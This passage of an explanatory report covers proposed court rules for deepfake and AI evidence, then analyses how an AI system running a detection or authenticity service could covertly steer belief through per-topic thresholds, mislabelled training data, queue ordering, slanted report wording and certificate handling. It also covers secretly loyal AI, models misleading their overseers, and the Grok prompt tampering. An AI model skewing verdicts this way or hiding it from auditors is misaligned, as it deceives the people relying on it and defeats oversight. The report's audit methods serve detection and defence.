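She would also need to pay someone to do that. Proskauer reports that several commenters on Rule 707 warned of an "uneven playing field" between litigants who can afford technical experts and those who can't. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) nevertheless wants an expert witness every time, because it argues that the paperwork would otherwise come mostly from the manufacturer, which has a strong incentive to exaggerate the tool's accuracy. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict. Always requiring an expert protects the tenant from an unreliable score but prevents her from using a good detector cheaply against a fake video of herself.

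### Do courts need new rules?

Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, wants a larger change than the committee does. She has argued that the judge alone should decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic, because jurors may be unable to identify a deepfake or may come to distrust everything they see. This would take the deepfake defence away from the jury, but a defendant would lose the chance to persuade jurors that the judge was wrong.

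Grimm and Grossman also think deepfakes need a rule, and told the committee so in their comments on Rule 707. They would use the Daubert factors for AI evidence that a party openly acknowledges as such. They say a court should exclude the output if the developer has kept the tool's method secret or never tested the tool properly.

The Justice Department voted against publishing Rule 707 in 2025, arguing that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. On deepfakes, Shapiro said that courts have handled edited photos for years, and that Rule 901(c) might encourage more challenges, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also expected judges to excuse criminal defendants from the draft's pretrial notice requirement. The department often offers recordings as evidence, so it would bear much of the extra burden, but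 opposing parties could misuse the rule as the department describes.

The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that the published version of Rule 707 could impose expert-level standards on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. The switch to the term "artificial intelligence" partly addresses this concern, but many ordinary cameras now use AI to process their pictures.

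Edward Cheng, a law professor, argues that no rule is necessary because once everyone knows that videos are easy to fake, jurors will trust a video only as much as they trust the witness who presents it. Capra replies that deepfakes would fool many jurors before they adapted, and that jurors who had lost trust in video generally would treat genuine and fake videos alike. His second point is stronger. An unpersuasive witness with genuine footage would be at a serious disadvantage in the world Cheng describes, although better authentication could help.

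### Boston, October 2026

The Advisory Committee heard two panels of experts in Boston on 15 October. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* reports that Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, did not expect there to be any scientific way of detecting AI-generated images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't distinguish media made by the newest models from authentic media. Both companies help to run C2PA, so they have reason to steer courts towards provenance. If Anderson is right, then as deepfakes become good enough to make Rule 901(c) necessary, a detector's score will become a poor way to meet the rule's first step.

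Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panel on Rule 707 had trouble separating AI output from the ordinary use of software, and describes the committee as apparently split. On 3 November, Overley (2026) wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Furman had said in May that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer. The committee did not publish it that summer, so December 2029 now looks like the earliest date.

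### Utah and Ontario

States can write their own rules without waiting for the federal committee. In January 2025 the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed Rules 707 and 901 as "in draft". That shows early interest in the same parts of the rulebook, but a draft has no force in court, and Utah's version may end up quite different from the federal text.

Ontario may move faster. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), written by a member of the subcommittee that drafted the proposals, reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent new rules to the attorney general for approval. Parties who openly rely on AI-generated evidence may have to identify the system, explain how its developers trained it, disclose their prompts and support its reliability. If a party hides its use of AI and the other side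 exposes it, the court would presume the evidence inadmissible. To have it admitted, the party would have to show that its value as evidence exceeds its prejudicial effect.

A detector's report is the output of an AI system, so the disclosure duties would probably apply to it. An Ontario landlord with an "86% fake" report might have to explain how the vendor trained the detector before he could use the score. The final wording is still confidential, but Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, has advised judges to use the draft as a practical guide in the meantime. The Toronto Lawyers' Association thinks existing law could serve the same purpose. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that federally appointed judges received updated guidance in October on AI tools and deepfakes.

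### Fifteen judges

The people drafting these rules have very few known cases to draw on. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US federal courts, surveyed every federal trial judge, and 931 of them (45%) replied. Only 15, or 1.6%, had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Of those who had not, 82% said they would require some initial evidence before considering such a claim, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

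The survey counted challenges, so a deepfake that nobody questioned would not appear in it. It also left out state courts, which handle most family disputes. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice to fake a threatening message, take it to any courthouse and get a restraining order every time. Judge Erica Yew of California believes AI-generated evidence is much more common than publicly reported, and knows of no central place where courts can record it.

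One reply to the survey described a defendant who pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating audio or video evidence. The fabrication had already led to another person's indictment. The deepfake issue arose only at sentencing, so no judge ruled on whether the recording was authentic.

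## How an AI running these services could shape belief

A platform's detector might wrongly flag 8% of genuine videos on most subjects but 16% of genuine videos about one protest movement. Someone looking at a single flagged video could not tell whether the error was deliberate. If the difference is deliberate and secret, it is covert steering, which means secretly skewing an authenticity service's verdicts to serve some purpose.

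There appears to be no documented case of an AI system doing this. The platform audits, detector tests and court records contain nothing like it, although nobody designed them to find it and successful steering would leave few traces. The case for worrying about it is an argument, supported by experiments on other kinds of software and by one episode at an AI company. The argument needs five things to be true of the same service at the same time:

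1. Other people rely on its verdicts.
2. An AI system produces the verdicts or runs the service.
3. Everyone expects errors, so any single wrong verdict is easy to excuse.
4. The AI system has a hidden aim, either its own or one that an owner or intruder planted.
5. Nobody compares the service's errors across topics.

### How far the conditions hold today

Some people and institutions rely on these services more than others. YouTube labels some videos based on its own detection system, but no court is known to have decided a case on a detector's score, and a finance department that phones to confirm requests before paying has little need for a detector. The experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives some idea of how readily people defer to software about what they see. On each of 300 trials, participants judged whether a set of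 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. The 33% is high given that participants had just looked at the faces themselves, but the faces were ambiguous, and a picture editor whose reputation is at stake might defer less.

The second condition is partly met. Nearly every detector is an AI system, but a network that only turns pixels into a score has no plans. The argument concerns more capable systems with some discretion, which are starting to appear. Biometric Update's *Startup launches deepfake detection capable of tracing images to specific tools* describes a product from the Canadian company Winston AI that examines an image with six forensic techniques. A "multimodal reasoning model", which works with images as well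 as text, then compiles the findings into a written report with a verdict and a confidence score. Winston AI says more than 10 million people use its platform, though that figure isn't specific to the new tool. Nothing suggests that the tool's reports are skewed. Little public information exists about whether companies also let AI systems label training files, adjust thresholds or approve certificates.

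The third condition has the most support. If a detector wrongly flags 8% of genuine clips, an outsider who submits 100 genuine clips on one topic should expect eight flags, but will get 12 or more about one time in ten by chance, which makes a slight bias hard to detect. A good reputation also makes people less likely to suspect bias. In an experiment on an automated fact-checker, reported in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people who read that the system was more accurate also thought it less biased. Calling the system "industry leading" as well as 97% accurate reduced suspicion further. Both effects were small, but it is a mistake to infer that an accurate service is unbiased, because a service can be right 97% of the time and still make all its mistakes against one side.

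The fifth condition largely holds for outsiders. Public tests of detectors mostly report overall scores, and none breaks down false positives by political subject, though vendors may do so privately. This condition is also the easiest to change, since that mainly requires a collection of files of known origin, sorted by topic.

### Where a hidden aim could come from

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the head of an AI company, or a few insiders, could train an AI system to have what they call a secret loyalty, meaning that it works for one person or group while appearing to serve its official purpose. If AI systems later do much of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal system could pass the loyalty on, so a single act of sabotage would affect many later products.

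For a group trying to seize state power, control of military systems would matter far more than a deepfake detector, but an authenticity service could still help. During a disputed election, for example, people who wanted to hide ballot-stuffing might only need the service to cast doubt on genuine footage for two days.

It is harder to argue that an AI system would develop such an aim by itself. In tests, current models have sometimes misled the people overseeing them, and auditors can struggle to uncover hidden aims that researchers have trained into models. So a model could have an undisclosed aim, but this doesn't show that any model aims to influence which videos people believe. Possible motives, such as discrediting leaked footage of an accident that the model caused, are speculative.

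There is better evidence that a person can quietly change a popular AI system. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it follows in every conversation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process.

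xAI didn't reveal what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When someone asked Grok whether its makers had programmed it to discuss the subject, it denied this, eWeek reports. An AI system's own account of its instructions is therefore poor evidence of what they are.

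If xAI's explanation is right, one employee was able to change what Grok told very many people without retraining it. People also ask Grok whether videos are real, so it already works as an informal authenticity service. The change was clumsy and lasted only hours, because Grok raised the subject even with people who had asked about baseball. An instruction to describe doubtful videos of one politician as "probably manipulated" would not have affected those conversations. xAI has since published Grok's prompts, which makes this kind of change harder to hide, but they can't reveal a preference trained into the model.

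### Training labels and thresholds

Suppose an AI system labels the 100,000 videos that will train a detector. Five hundred of them show one protest movement, and the system marks 100 genuine protest videos as synthetic. Only 0.1% of the labels are wrong, so the detector's overall accuracy should hardly change. But it might rate that movement's footage as more likely to be synthetic, perhaps because of the lighting or the type of phone its members use. An engineer who checked 1,000 labels at random would find one false label on average, and would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

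Mislabeling training data is an unreliable way to steer a detector, however. The network might learn nothing useful from 100 bad labels, or it might learn to distrust all night-time footage, which would draw attention. Retraining on fresh data might also remove the effect.

A threshold is much easier to change for one topic alone. If software running NVIDIA's detector used a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5 for a single topic, it would flag 120 more of every 1,000 genuine videos on that topic, judging by the company's published error rates. The people who filmed them would have no way to notice the change, especially if the service withheld its scores, as Young and colleagues recommend to make attacks harder. An engineer could find the change in the settings, or in a log of who had altered them, if the service kept one that the AI system could not edit.

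Moving a detector's threshold changes the verdict only for videos that score between the old value and the new one. A sharp original recording that scores 0.1 passes either way. The risk is greatest for dark, compressed clips sent through messaging apps, and a lot of footage from protests and wars arrives in this form.

### The order of the queue

An AI system can also steer a service without giving a wrong verdict, by choosing the order in which clips are reviewed. Suppose a detector sends 968 clips a day to reviewers who have time for 500. If the AI orders the queue, it decides which clips wait until the next day. Reviewers might then correctly approve a genuine video that embarrasses a candidate, but only on the day after the vote.

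The best evidence that order alone can influence people comes from search engines. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) asked people to research two candidates for prime minister of Australia on a mock search engine. One group saw pages favouring Julia Gillard at the top, another saw pages favouring Tony Abbott there, and a control group saw a mixture. In the largest experiment with these candidates, which had 2,100 American participants, the researchers also disguised the bias by putting a page that favoured the other candidate in third place.

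Of the 1,400 people in the two biased groups, the number who said they would vote for the favoured candidate rose from 701 (50%) to 961 (69%), according to the full paper, which Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the US Senate. The researchers describe this as a 37.1% increase. More than 91% of people in these groups showed no sign of noticing the bias. The 120 who did notice shifted at least as much as the rest, so noticing the bias didn't seem to protect them.

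These Americans knew almost nothing about Australian politicians. The effect was much smaller among 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 election, who knew the candidates well. The favoured candidate gained 10.6% there, and 99.5% of participants showed no awareness of the bias. The Indian result is probably the better guide to footage of a famous politician, and the American one to footage of a stranger.

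In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) found increases of 17.8% to 30.9% on three topics outside elections, among 1,137 people without strong views. They ran two of the three experiments in 2016. Epstein has been involved in most of this research, but his team for *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), which replicated the effect with 3,600 people in 39 countries, included three researchers from Northeastern University.

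Reviewers are supposed to look at everything in a review queue eventually, unlike people reading a page of search results, but both the queue and the page leave little evidence of how items were ordered. Epstein and Li point out that a search engine generates its results on the spot and they then disappear, so investigators cannot inspect them later. A company could avoid this problem by recording when each clip joined the queue and when somebody reviewed it, so that a supervisor could see whether clips on one subject waited longer. A witness facing a slow queue can also send the video to another newsroom.

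### The written explanation

A language model writing a report like Winston AI's makes many small choices of wording. If the noise in the face doesn't match the noise in the background, the model can write that this often happens after compression, or that it is consistent with a face swap. Both statements may be true, and the confidence score can be the same either way, but an editor who reads the second is more likely to drop the picture.

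Experiments on writing assistants suggest that people often fail to notice influence of this kind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and those they gave in a survey afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that participants were twice as likely to write in agreement with a biased assistant, and that most didn't notice its bias.

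*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments, with 2,582 people, in which an assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, attitudes shifted even among people who didn't use the suggested text. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, made no difference.

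Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which reports three experiments on classification tasks. In two of them, people who knew the AI could be wrong followed its biased advice less often and made fewer errors. In the third, warned people still followed bad suggestions while the AI was helping, but they copied its bias less when they later worked alone. Warnings may have worked better here because a classification, unlike an opinion on the death penalty, has a right answer that a warned person can look for. Whether a video is genuine also has a right answer, but most people who consult an authenticity service have no way to find it.

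An AI system that writes explanations may also be unusually good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity.

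The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply quickly. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the AI was limited to about 51 words and had to wait about a minute and a half before each reply, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that a long, detailed forensic report gives an AI more room to persuade than a one-line verdict does. But the experiments tested open arguments about policy in two-way conversations. Readers of a forensic report may be less guarded because it doesn't look like an attempt to persuade, or they may skip to the score.

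Young and colleagues recommend research into making detectors' predictions easier to explain. Better explanations would help a forensic specialist, who can compare a report's wording with the underlying measurements and notice if reports always give one party the benefit of the doubt. They would help an editor on deadline less, because the editor can't tell whether a remark about sensor noise is fair.

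### Certificates, display and what outsiders can recheck

An AI system that handled applications for signing certificates could favour some companies without breaking any rule. It might ask the makers of one camera app for three extra rounds of documents and delay their certificate until after an election. The developers would notice the delay but might not know that other applicants had waited less. Revoking a certificate is faster, and a report of a stolen key would provide the excuse. It is also easier to notice, because the app's new photos would fail in any validator that checked for revocation. Photos that already had a trusted timestamp should still pass.

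Issuing a certificate to the wrong party could do more damage, since a forger could use it to sign any number of false photographs. C2PA's public list of conforming products limits this risk, because anyone can check whether the product named in a certificate is on it. But the list would not expose an impostor whose certificate named a listed product.

A platform could also steer belief more simply, through what it displays. It could show what an edit changed, such as the paper cup missing from the bridge photo, on most subjects but give only an "AI-edited" label on others. Affected viewers could see the label, but each would see only their own feed and have nothing to compare it with. A journalist who collected screenshots from many accounts might find the pattern.

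Signatures leave much less room for false verdicts than detectors do. If a platform's validator reported a properly signed photo as invalid, the photographer could run other software on the same file and publish the result. One file might be enough to alert others, while an outsider would need hundreds to show that a detector was skewed. Young and colleagues call a signature on the original file "the only trustable protection" against claims that a real picture is fake. But the Maryland team found that honest validators also give conflicting results, which weakens this protection because a false result could be mistaken for a disagreement about the rules.

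The absence of a record is also much harder to check than a signature. Young and colleagues suggest research into a central collection of the databases that store manifests, which could make it easier to recover a record that a website had stripped from a file. Whoever ran the collection could not forge a signed manifest without a trusted signing key. But an AI system running it could falsely answer "no record found" for certain photographs. A photographer who had kept the signed originals could prove the answer false, but a reader who had never seen the original manifests could not.

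### A fraud emergency

A sudden wave of fraud could cause many organisations to adopt the same service before anyone had tested it properly. Suppose criminals with cloned voices empty thousands of bank accounts in two weeks, and a regulator gives banks a month to start screening every call. Few companies could handle that volume. A proper test would need genuine recordings in many languages and accents, and arranging this would take longer than a month, so the banks would accept the supplier's own accuracy figures. Phone companies and platforms might then connect to the same system because it was already running.

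The banks would then find it hard to leave, because they would have built their procedures around one company's scores, and the staff who used to call customers back would have other jobs. Checks that an organisation postpones in a hurry can also stay postponed, as seems to have happened with independent checks in C2PA's Conformance Program.

If all banks used the same supplier, a hidden preference in its detector would affect every bank at once, and none could compare its verdicts with those of another supplier's detector. If the banks used several suppliers, a hidden preference in one detector would affect only some of them.

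A steered service could make the emergency look worse. At NVIDIA's published rates, its detector would flag 1,934 clips in a set of 10,000 that includes 200 synthetic ones if the threshold were 0.5, and 3,132 if it were 0.3. A company that lowered the threshold could announce a 62% rise in suspected deepfakes even though the number of fakes hadn't changed.

None of this is inevitable. Banks could respond to the same emergency by delaying large transfers and calling customers back, which would work regardless of the detector's result. A regulator could require at least two suppliers, or set an expiry date for contracts signed in a hurry. Judging by the FBI's figure of about $5 million in "distress" scam losses for 2025, the United States does not seem close to an emergency of this size, even allowing for victims who did not realize AI was involved.

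### Dependence without a hidden aim

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a different danger that doesn't require any AI system to deceive anyone. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, take part and cooperate. As AI systems take over more of those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and people lose the means to correct them. Each step may look sensible to those who take it because the AI is cheaper or faster.

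This could happen in a single newsroom. It buys a detector to help its picture desk, finds that the detector is usually right, and doesn't replace two editors when they retire. Some years later, nobody on the staff knows how to match a street in a video to satellite pictures, so nobody can tell when the detector is wrong. If the detector's developers have meanwhile used its old verdicts to label new training data, its early mistakes will have shaped what it classifies as genuine.

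This account is more plausible than a plot because it doesn't need the fourth condition, the least certain of the five. Unlike a plot, it would produce errors that follow from cost and habit and need not favour anyone in particular, although they could still fall mostly on people whose footage was rare in the training data. There is little sign that serious newsrooms have gone this far. Suspilne, for example, describes its system as under editorial supervision.

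### Owners, rivals and people who never look

A service's owner is probably a more pressing covert-steering risk than its AI. The owner already controls the threshold, often has political or commercial interests, and doesn't need to hide anything from a supervisor. Even in the Grok episode, xAI blamed a person who bypassed the rules. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would accept much of this, since a secretly loyal AI usually serves somebody. But such an AI reduces the number of people who have to keep the secret. An owner who wanted employees to skew thousands of verdicts by hand would need engineers and reviewers, any of whom might refuse or talk to a reporter. With a secretly loyal AI, the owner might need only one helper at the start. The same precautions, such as requiring two people to approve each change to the settings, apply to both the owner and the AI.

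Competition is another reason for doubt, because a rival service can contradict a skewed verdict in public. But honest detectors often disagree, so one more disagreement might not stand out. In results reported by Deshmukh and colleagues, commercial detectors caught between 25% and 99% of the fakes in the same set of 100 images. Rivals would help expose a skewed service only if someone tracked the verdicts and noticed that one service was repeatedly the exception on one subject. Rival services might also license the same language model to write their reports, in which case they could share its hidden aim. Still, a choice of services makes steering less valuable, since a newspaper that doubts one verdict can get a second.

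Few people consult these verdicts. Most posts have no label, and the label experiments found mostly modest effects on belief, so changing labels would be an inefficient way to mislead millions of viewers. An AI would have more effect by steering the moderators and editors who decide what everyone else sees. A news agency's picture desk may have only a dozen people, but if they drop a genuine photograph because a detector flagged it, none of the agency's subscribers will receive it.

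## How to tell a steered service from a faulty one

Certification authorities have vouched for websites far longer than for photographs, so their history with websites is the closest available record of how outsiders catch an authority that vouches for the wrong party. A website's certificate ties its address to a public key. Anyone who obtains one for google.com without Google's knowledge, and can intercept a user's traffic, can pose as Gmail without most browsers showing a warning. DigiNotar and Symantec both issued certificates that the owners of the addresses had never requested, DigiNotar because of a hacker and Symantec apparently because of careless testing.

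### DigiNotar and Symantec

According to *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder entered the outer network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. Staff discovered the problem on 19 July only because they had repaired a broken routine test, which showed that the certificates issued didn't match the company's office records. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find and believed by the end of July that it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed one that covered Google's addresses.

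On 28 August, a Gmail user with an Iranian internet provider posted a warning he had seen in Chrome, which ran an extra check on Google's own certificates. Attackers had by then been using a false certificate for weeks. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran, though this is only a rough guide to the number of people because several can share an address.

The investigators identified 531 false DigiNotar certificates and could not rule out more. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates and had tampered with the logs stored on them. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. An independent auditor had examined it every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

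Symantec was a much larger authority, with more than 30% of valid website certificates in January 2015. That year it admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the five organisations they named, including Google. Google's engineers found several more in a few minutes by searching public logs, according to Sleevi's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015). Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered.

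In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched the same logs for certificates containing words such as "test". He found 127 that a Symantec partner, CrossCert, had issued. According to Symantec's own account, Medin's *Symantec Response T* (2017), Symantec's software had correctly flagged these certificates, but CrossCert's managers had overridden the flags. Most flags were false alarms, so staff were used to clearing them. The auditors missed the 127 because CrossCert had issued them all outside the audit period. The auditors also said that CrossCert, for budget reasons, had reduced the list of issuing authorities they could sample, but they hadn't mentioned this limit in their report.

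Google announced in March 2017 that the number of certificates Symantec had wrongly issued had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. The Hacker News (2017) reports that Symantec called that figure "exaggerated and misleading". Google withdrew its trust gradually, partly because sudden removal would have produced so many errors that people might have learned to ignore security warnings. Under the final timetable in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from October 2018. Symantec's size made it hard to remove even after Google had lost confidence in it, and a detector that most banks used would present the same difficulty.

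### How a public log exposes a false certificate

The DigiNotar breach prompted the introduction of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search. The project's website, also called Certificate Transparency, describes how it works:

1. A website's owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the applicant controls the address.
2. The authority creates a draft that contains the same information but that browsers will not accept, and sends it to several independent logs.
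3. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority attaches the receipts to the finished certificate. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
5. Each log adds the new entry to a tree of hashes. It hashes every certificate, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one "root" hash covers the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root.
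6. Programs called monitors check that each new version of the log still contains everything in the old one. They also alert website owners to new certificates for their addresses.

Chrome won't validate a certificate that doesn't meet the requirements of Google's *Certificate Transparency* policy, so a forger who wants Chrome to accept a false certificate has to put it in a log that the website's owner can see. The log can't prevent the forgery or identify the forger, but the owner can detect the false certificate by comparing the log with the certificates it requested.

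Public logs expose a bad certificate only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. All 12 appeared in public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs and sells monitoring to other companies, yet it noticed nothing for 18 months. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that its system didn't send alerts for numerical addresses, that it had too many certificates to review by hand, and that it had left alerts off for some of its own domains. Its staff then misjudged the first two outside reports. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky, because most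 software that uses this address doesn't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left them out.

### What would work for photographs and detectors

Most of this system could carry over to C2PA. A signing certificate names a product or organisation, and a company such as Nikon knows which certificates it has requested. If authorities had to log every signing certificate, and validators rejected any without a receipt, Nikon could find one issued to an impostor. It can't do this with C2PA's trust lists, because they include the authorities but not the certificates those authorities issue, as the Content Authenticity Initiative explains. The IPTC's list for news publishers does include each publisher's certificate, so the BBC could notice a second BBC entry. But one organisation can edit that list, so it lacks a log's protection against quiet deletion.

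Such a log would be hard to introduce while C2PA makes even revocation checks optional for validators. It also wouldn't have helped with the picture of the pug in the cockpit, because a genuine Nikon camera signed it with a properly issued certificate. Because individual phones can have their own certificates, the log might become very large, and its designers would have to make sure it didn't help anyone trace a photographer.

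Detectors are much less suited to public logs. An operator could log a hash of each file, the detector's version, the threshold and the verdict, which would stop it from changing past records. But a monitor reading "0.62, synthetic" couldn't tell that the clip was genuine. The person who filmed it would know, but may never hear that a newsroom checked it. Nothing would block an unlogged verdict the way Chrome rejects an unlogged certificate, since an editor can act on a score read out over the phone. A single wrong verdict is also not damning, unlike a single false certificate, so outsiders need statistics to show that a detector's mistakes follow a suspicious pattern.

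### How many clips an audit needs

Suppose a detector wrongly calls genuine clips fake 2% of the time, but 4% of the time when they embarrass one political party. An auditor collects clips known to be genuine, submits them, and compares the two rates. By convention, the audit should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if the rates are really equal, and should find the difference 80% of the time if it exists. (Statisticians call the second figure the test's power.) The number of clips needed in each group is roughly:

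*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and 7.85 comes from choosing a 5% significance level and 80% power. For error rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 clips per group. The auditor should see about 23 false flags in one group and 46 in the other, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

The auditor might instead take a random sample of all clips about the party, of which only one in ten is embarrassing. The error rate is 2% for nine-tenths of the sample and 4% for the other tenth, so the average is 2.2%. The audit needs about 80,700 clips per group to distinguish 2.2% from 2%.

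Shrinking the difference from 2 percentage points to 0.2 would by itself require 100 times as many clips, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The actual increase is about 71 times, because lower error rates also vary a little less. An auditor who stuck with 1,140 clips per group would expect about 23 false flags in one group and 25 in the other, and would report a significant difference only about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest service.

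Testing the embarrassing clips separately brings the required sample back to 1,140 clips per group. The auditor may have to look through about 11,400 clips about the party to find that many, but only has to establish the origin of the ones selected, which takes the most work. The selection doesn't have to match the steerer's targets perfectly. If the service treats only half the selected clips differently, the error rate across the selection is 3%, and about 3,800 clips per group would be enough.

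Averaging dilutes brief steering in the same way. If the service doubled its error rate on the party's clips for one week before an election, an audit averaging over the whole year would need about 2.1 million clips per group to detect the change.

The auditor has to decide which clips count as embarrassing before seeing any verdicts, and preferably should have the clips sorted by people who never see the verdicts. Otherwise the auditor can too easily keep redrawing the categories until one looks suspicious. An auditor who tests 20 subjects at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The usual correction is to test each subject at the 0.25% level, which raises the number of clips needed to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one to about 2,170 per group.

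An auditor can get known-genuine clips by filming staged events, because a clip only has to be an unaltered recording. For example, the auditor could film actors at two staged rallies with the same phones, street and light, and change only the banners. This wouldn't work for a real politician's gaffe, for which the auditor would need original files from a broadcaster.

If the service can see a caption or an account name, an auditor can submit the same file twice with only that information changed, a test that needs far fewer than a thousand clips. A detector that examines only pixels should return the same score both times. If the score is reliably higher when the caption names the opposition, something other than the picture is affecting the result.

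### Innocent explanations

A statistically significant difference makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that anyone intended the difference. Skewed training data is probably the most common innocent cause. If developers trained a detector mainly on daylight footage from good cameras, it may make more mistakes on clips from a movement whose members film at night with cheap phones. The auditor can also create a false difference, for example by collecting one party's clips from its press office and the other's from supporters' group chats.

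Suppose 1% of services are steered, and an audit finds a gap in 80% of those but also in 20% of honest services because of skewed data. A service with a gap then has only about a 4% chance of being steered. Suppose a second, better-controlled test compares the party's embarrassing clips with its harmless ones, recorded in similar conditions, and finds a gap in 80% of steered services but only 5% of honest ones. If the tests err independently, a service that fails both has about a 39% chance of being steered, which is enough to justify an investigation but not an accusation.

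Different observations call for different follow-up checks:

| Observation | If it is an ordinary fault | If someone is steering | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors favour one side | Harmless clips filmed in the same conditions suffer as much | The gap appears mainly in clips that could hurt or help someone | Match clips for quality, light and language, then compare embarrassing with harmless ones |
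| Errors cluster before a vote or verdict | There are more errors because there are more uploads, or the error rate rises on unrelated subjects too | The error rate rises on the relevant subject and falls again afterwards | Submit similar sets of known-genuine clips every week and compare rates instead of totals |
| The threshold changes without explanation | The change affects every subject and coincides with a software update or a wave of fakes | The change affects one subject or customer, and someone may reverse it later | Compare the settings with an outside copy of the change log, and rerun old clips at both thresholds |
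| The service disagrees with rival tools | Disagreements are spread across subjects and are worst for dark or compressed clips | The same service is repeatedly the exception on one subject | Trace the disputed clips to their original files |

None of these checks is conclusive. An engineer might lower the threshold a week before an election because fakes have increased, and this would look like steering in two rows of the table. Asking for the evidence behind the change should help, since an honest engineer can probably show the fakes that prompted it.

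A company can also steer a detector by choosing skewed training data. Showing that the detector fails on night-time footage therefore explains its errors but doesn't rule out steering. Investigators would also need to know whether staff had noticed the problem, and whether they fixed similar problems faster when another group complained.

### Who did it?

An audit of verdicts can't show whether a human or an AI steered the service. Lowering the threshold for one subject produces the same wrong verdicts on the same clips, whether the change was made by the owner, an engineer, an intruder or an AI system that manages the settings.

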